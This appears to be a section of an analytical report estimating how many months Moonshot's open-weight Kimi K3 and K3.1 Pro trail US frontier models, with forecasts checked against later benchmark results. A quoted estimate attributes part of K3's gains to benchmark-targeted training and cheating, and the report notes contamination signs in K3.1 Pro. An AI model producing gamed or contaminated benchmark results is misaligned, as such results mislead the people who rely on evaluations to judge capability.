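Lambert's range of three to five months and Zvi's median of six summarize many kinds of evidence, so no single formula can reproduce them. The two estimates overlap, since Zvi's minimum of four months falls inside Lambert's range. As a check, Zvi compared K3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, 100 days before K3. He thought K3 was still solidly behind it, which meant a lag of more than three months.

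### Where observers really disagreed

The evidence favours Zvi's view that "K3 is no Mythos" over Fortune's (2026) description of K3 as "a Mythos-level model". Anthropic had published only its own version of the ECI for Mythos Preview. scaling01 converted this to about 161 points on Epoch AI's scale, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. K3's preliminary score was well below that, at 155.5, and the two intervals barely overlapped. UK AISI and CAISI also found K3 significantly worse than the best closed models at hacking, the skill for which Mythos was best known.

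Sources also disagreed about whether the general lag had fallen to weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on Arena's rankings, where K3 was first for front-end code and ahead of Opus 4.8 in the broader text ranking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also argued that China had caught up. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he thought K3 had disproved the usual estimate that Chinese models were six to eight months behind.

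A lag of weeks fairly describes K3's position on the Intelligence Index, but it is too short as a general estimate because it leaves out mathematics and the broader ECI. Even K3's Arena results were uneven, since it placed only ninth in the text ranking Latent Space reported. Zvi objects that people repeatedly conclude from one impressive benchmark result that America has lost its lead, as many did after DeepSeek released R1.

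Lambert and Zvi also disagreed about how surprising K3 was. Lambert thought it had reduced the lag from a "debated 6-9 months" to between three and five. Zvi agreed that the lag was the shortest yet, but pointed out that K3's preliminary ECI was exactly on the Chinese trend. scaling01's calculations support Lambert on the Intelligence Index, where K3 was about a month and a half behind, compared with 2.9 months on the trend lines. They support Zvi on the ECI, where K3's lag differed from the trend's by less than a month.

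K3's ability on unfamiliar problems was harder to judge. Gavin Leech, whom Zvi quotes, guessed that only 10% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains came from improvements that would carry over to new kinds of task. He attributed 15% to distillation from Claude and 65% to a combination of training aimed at benchmarks, shallow learning of common uses, and cheating. Leech gave no measurements. K3's strong result on the private AA-Briefcase test suggests that its skill at office work did not come only from memorised answers, though Moonshot could still have trained it heavily for such work.

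Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a broader version of the same argument a few days after the launch. He wrote in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but "sometimes lack a bit of the generalization magic juice" of closed ones. His evidence was AISI's finding that earlier open-weight models were further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. As a competitor, Anthropic benefits if people believe this.

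Some early users compared K3 directly with closed models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI, thought it was about as good a coding agent as the best public models of the first quarter of 2026. That would put K3 roughly three and a half to six and a half months behind. Another user asked K3, GPT-5.6 Pro and Fable 5 to solve a difficult machine-learning design problem. K3's answer was complicated and unworkable, GPT-5.6 Pro's was complicated but workable, and Fable 5's was simpler and workable. A third user, Eleanor Berger, thought K3 was the first open-weight model to deserve its benchmark ranking, though Zvi noted that almost everyone else disagreed.

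These impressions are useful because they cover problems that benchmarks may miss, but none came from a blind test. Moonshot's service was also slow and overloaded that week, so some people could hardly use the model before judging it.

### July's forecasts and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Several people made predictions in July that later results can check. The table compares them with what had happened by early December.

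| Forecast | Later result |
|---|---|
| Zvi: an open-weight model reaches Mythos's level by the end of 2026, unless the Chinese government intervenes | Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index by 4 November |
| scaling01: Moonshot reaches Mythos Preview's ECI score around 23 December 2026 (90% interval 7 November to 22 February) | K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 earlier than this, but on a different index |
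| scaling01: the trend for all Chinese developers reaches that score around 7 March 2027 | As above |
| Analysts, according to Fortune: no Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027 | K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 about two months earlier |
| scaling01: Moonshot overtakes Anthropic on the Intelligence Index in February 2027 | Not yet due; in October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 |

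Zvi's forecast did well. Fable 5 isn't quite the same as Mythos Preview, but scaling01 put their ECI scores only about one point apart. If K3.1 Pro was at least as good as Mythos Preview, an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview within 211 days (6.9 months) of Anthropic's announcement.

This does not fully settle Zvi's forecast, which included Mythos's most distinctive ability, combining skills and working autonomously at scale. AISI's December tests support him here too, since K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 in long simulated attacks. But the tests did not separately measure K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks, which Moonshot had reduced. The signs of contamination in K3.1 Pro are another reason to be careful with its index scores.

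scaling01's forecasts look too slow, but the Progress Index cannot prove it. K3 itself had been much closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis' other index than on the ECI. K3.1 Pro could likewise have passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index before reaching 161 on the ECI. Only an ECI score for K3.1 Pro would show whether Moonshot beat the December date.

The least accurate forecasts were that Chinese developers would need until 2027. Fortune was wrong to describe K3 as Mythos-level in July, but right that Chinese models were improving faster than the analysts had expected. The claim that China had already caught up also did poorly, since even K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, down from 95 for K3.

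K3.1 Pro also helps explain why the pretraining estimate differs from the general ones. Moonshot presents it as K3 with much more post-training. If the base model did not change, its pretraining matched that of closed models from about mid-November 2025, by Greenblatt's estimate. The pretraining lag would then have grown from eight months in July to nearly 12 by 4 November. Over the same period, the lag on the Progress Index fell by a month. Moonshot was therefore able to catch up with recent closed models on that index with a base model that was well behind the frontier.

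scaling01 had suggested in July that the apparent catch-up was partly a matter of timing. Anthropic and OpenAI had probably finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and scaling01 thought nobody would have talked about China catching up if those models had already been on sale. For Fable 5.1, this argument has held up poorly, because K3.1 Pro matched it on the Progress Index after only 64 days. It has held up better for GPT-6 Astra, which was far ahead of K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench Science and on AISI's hardest simulated attack.
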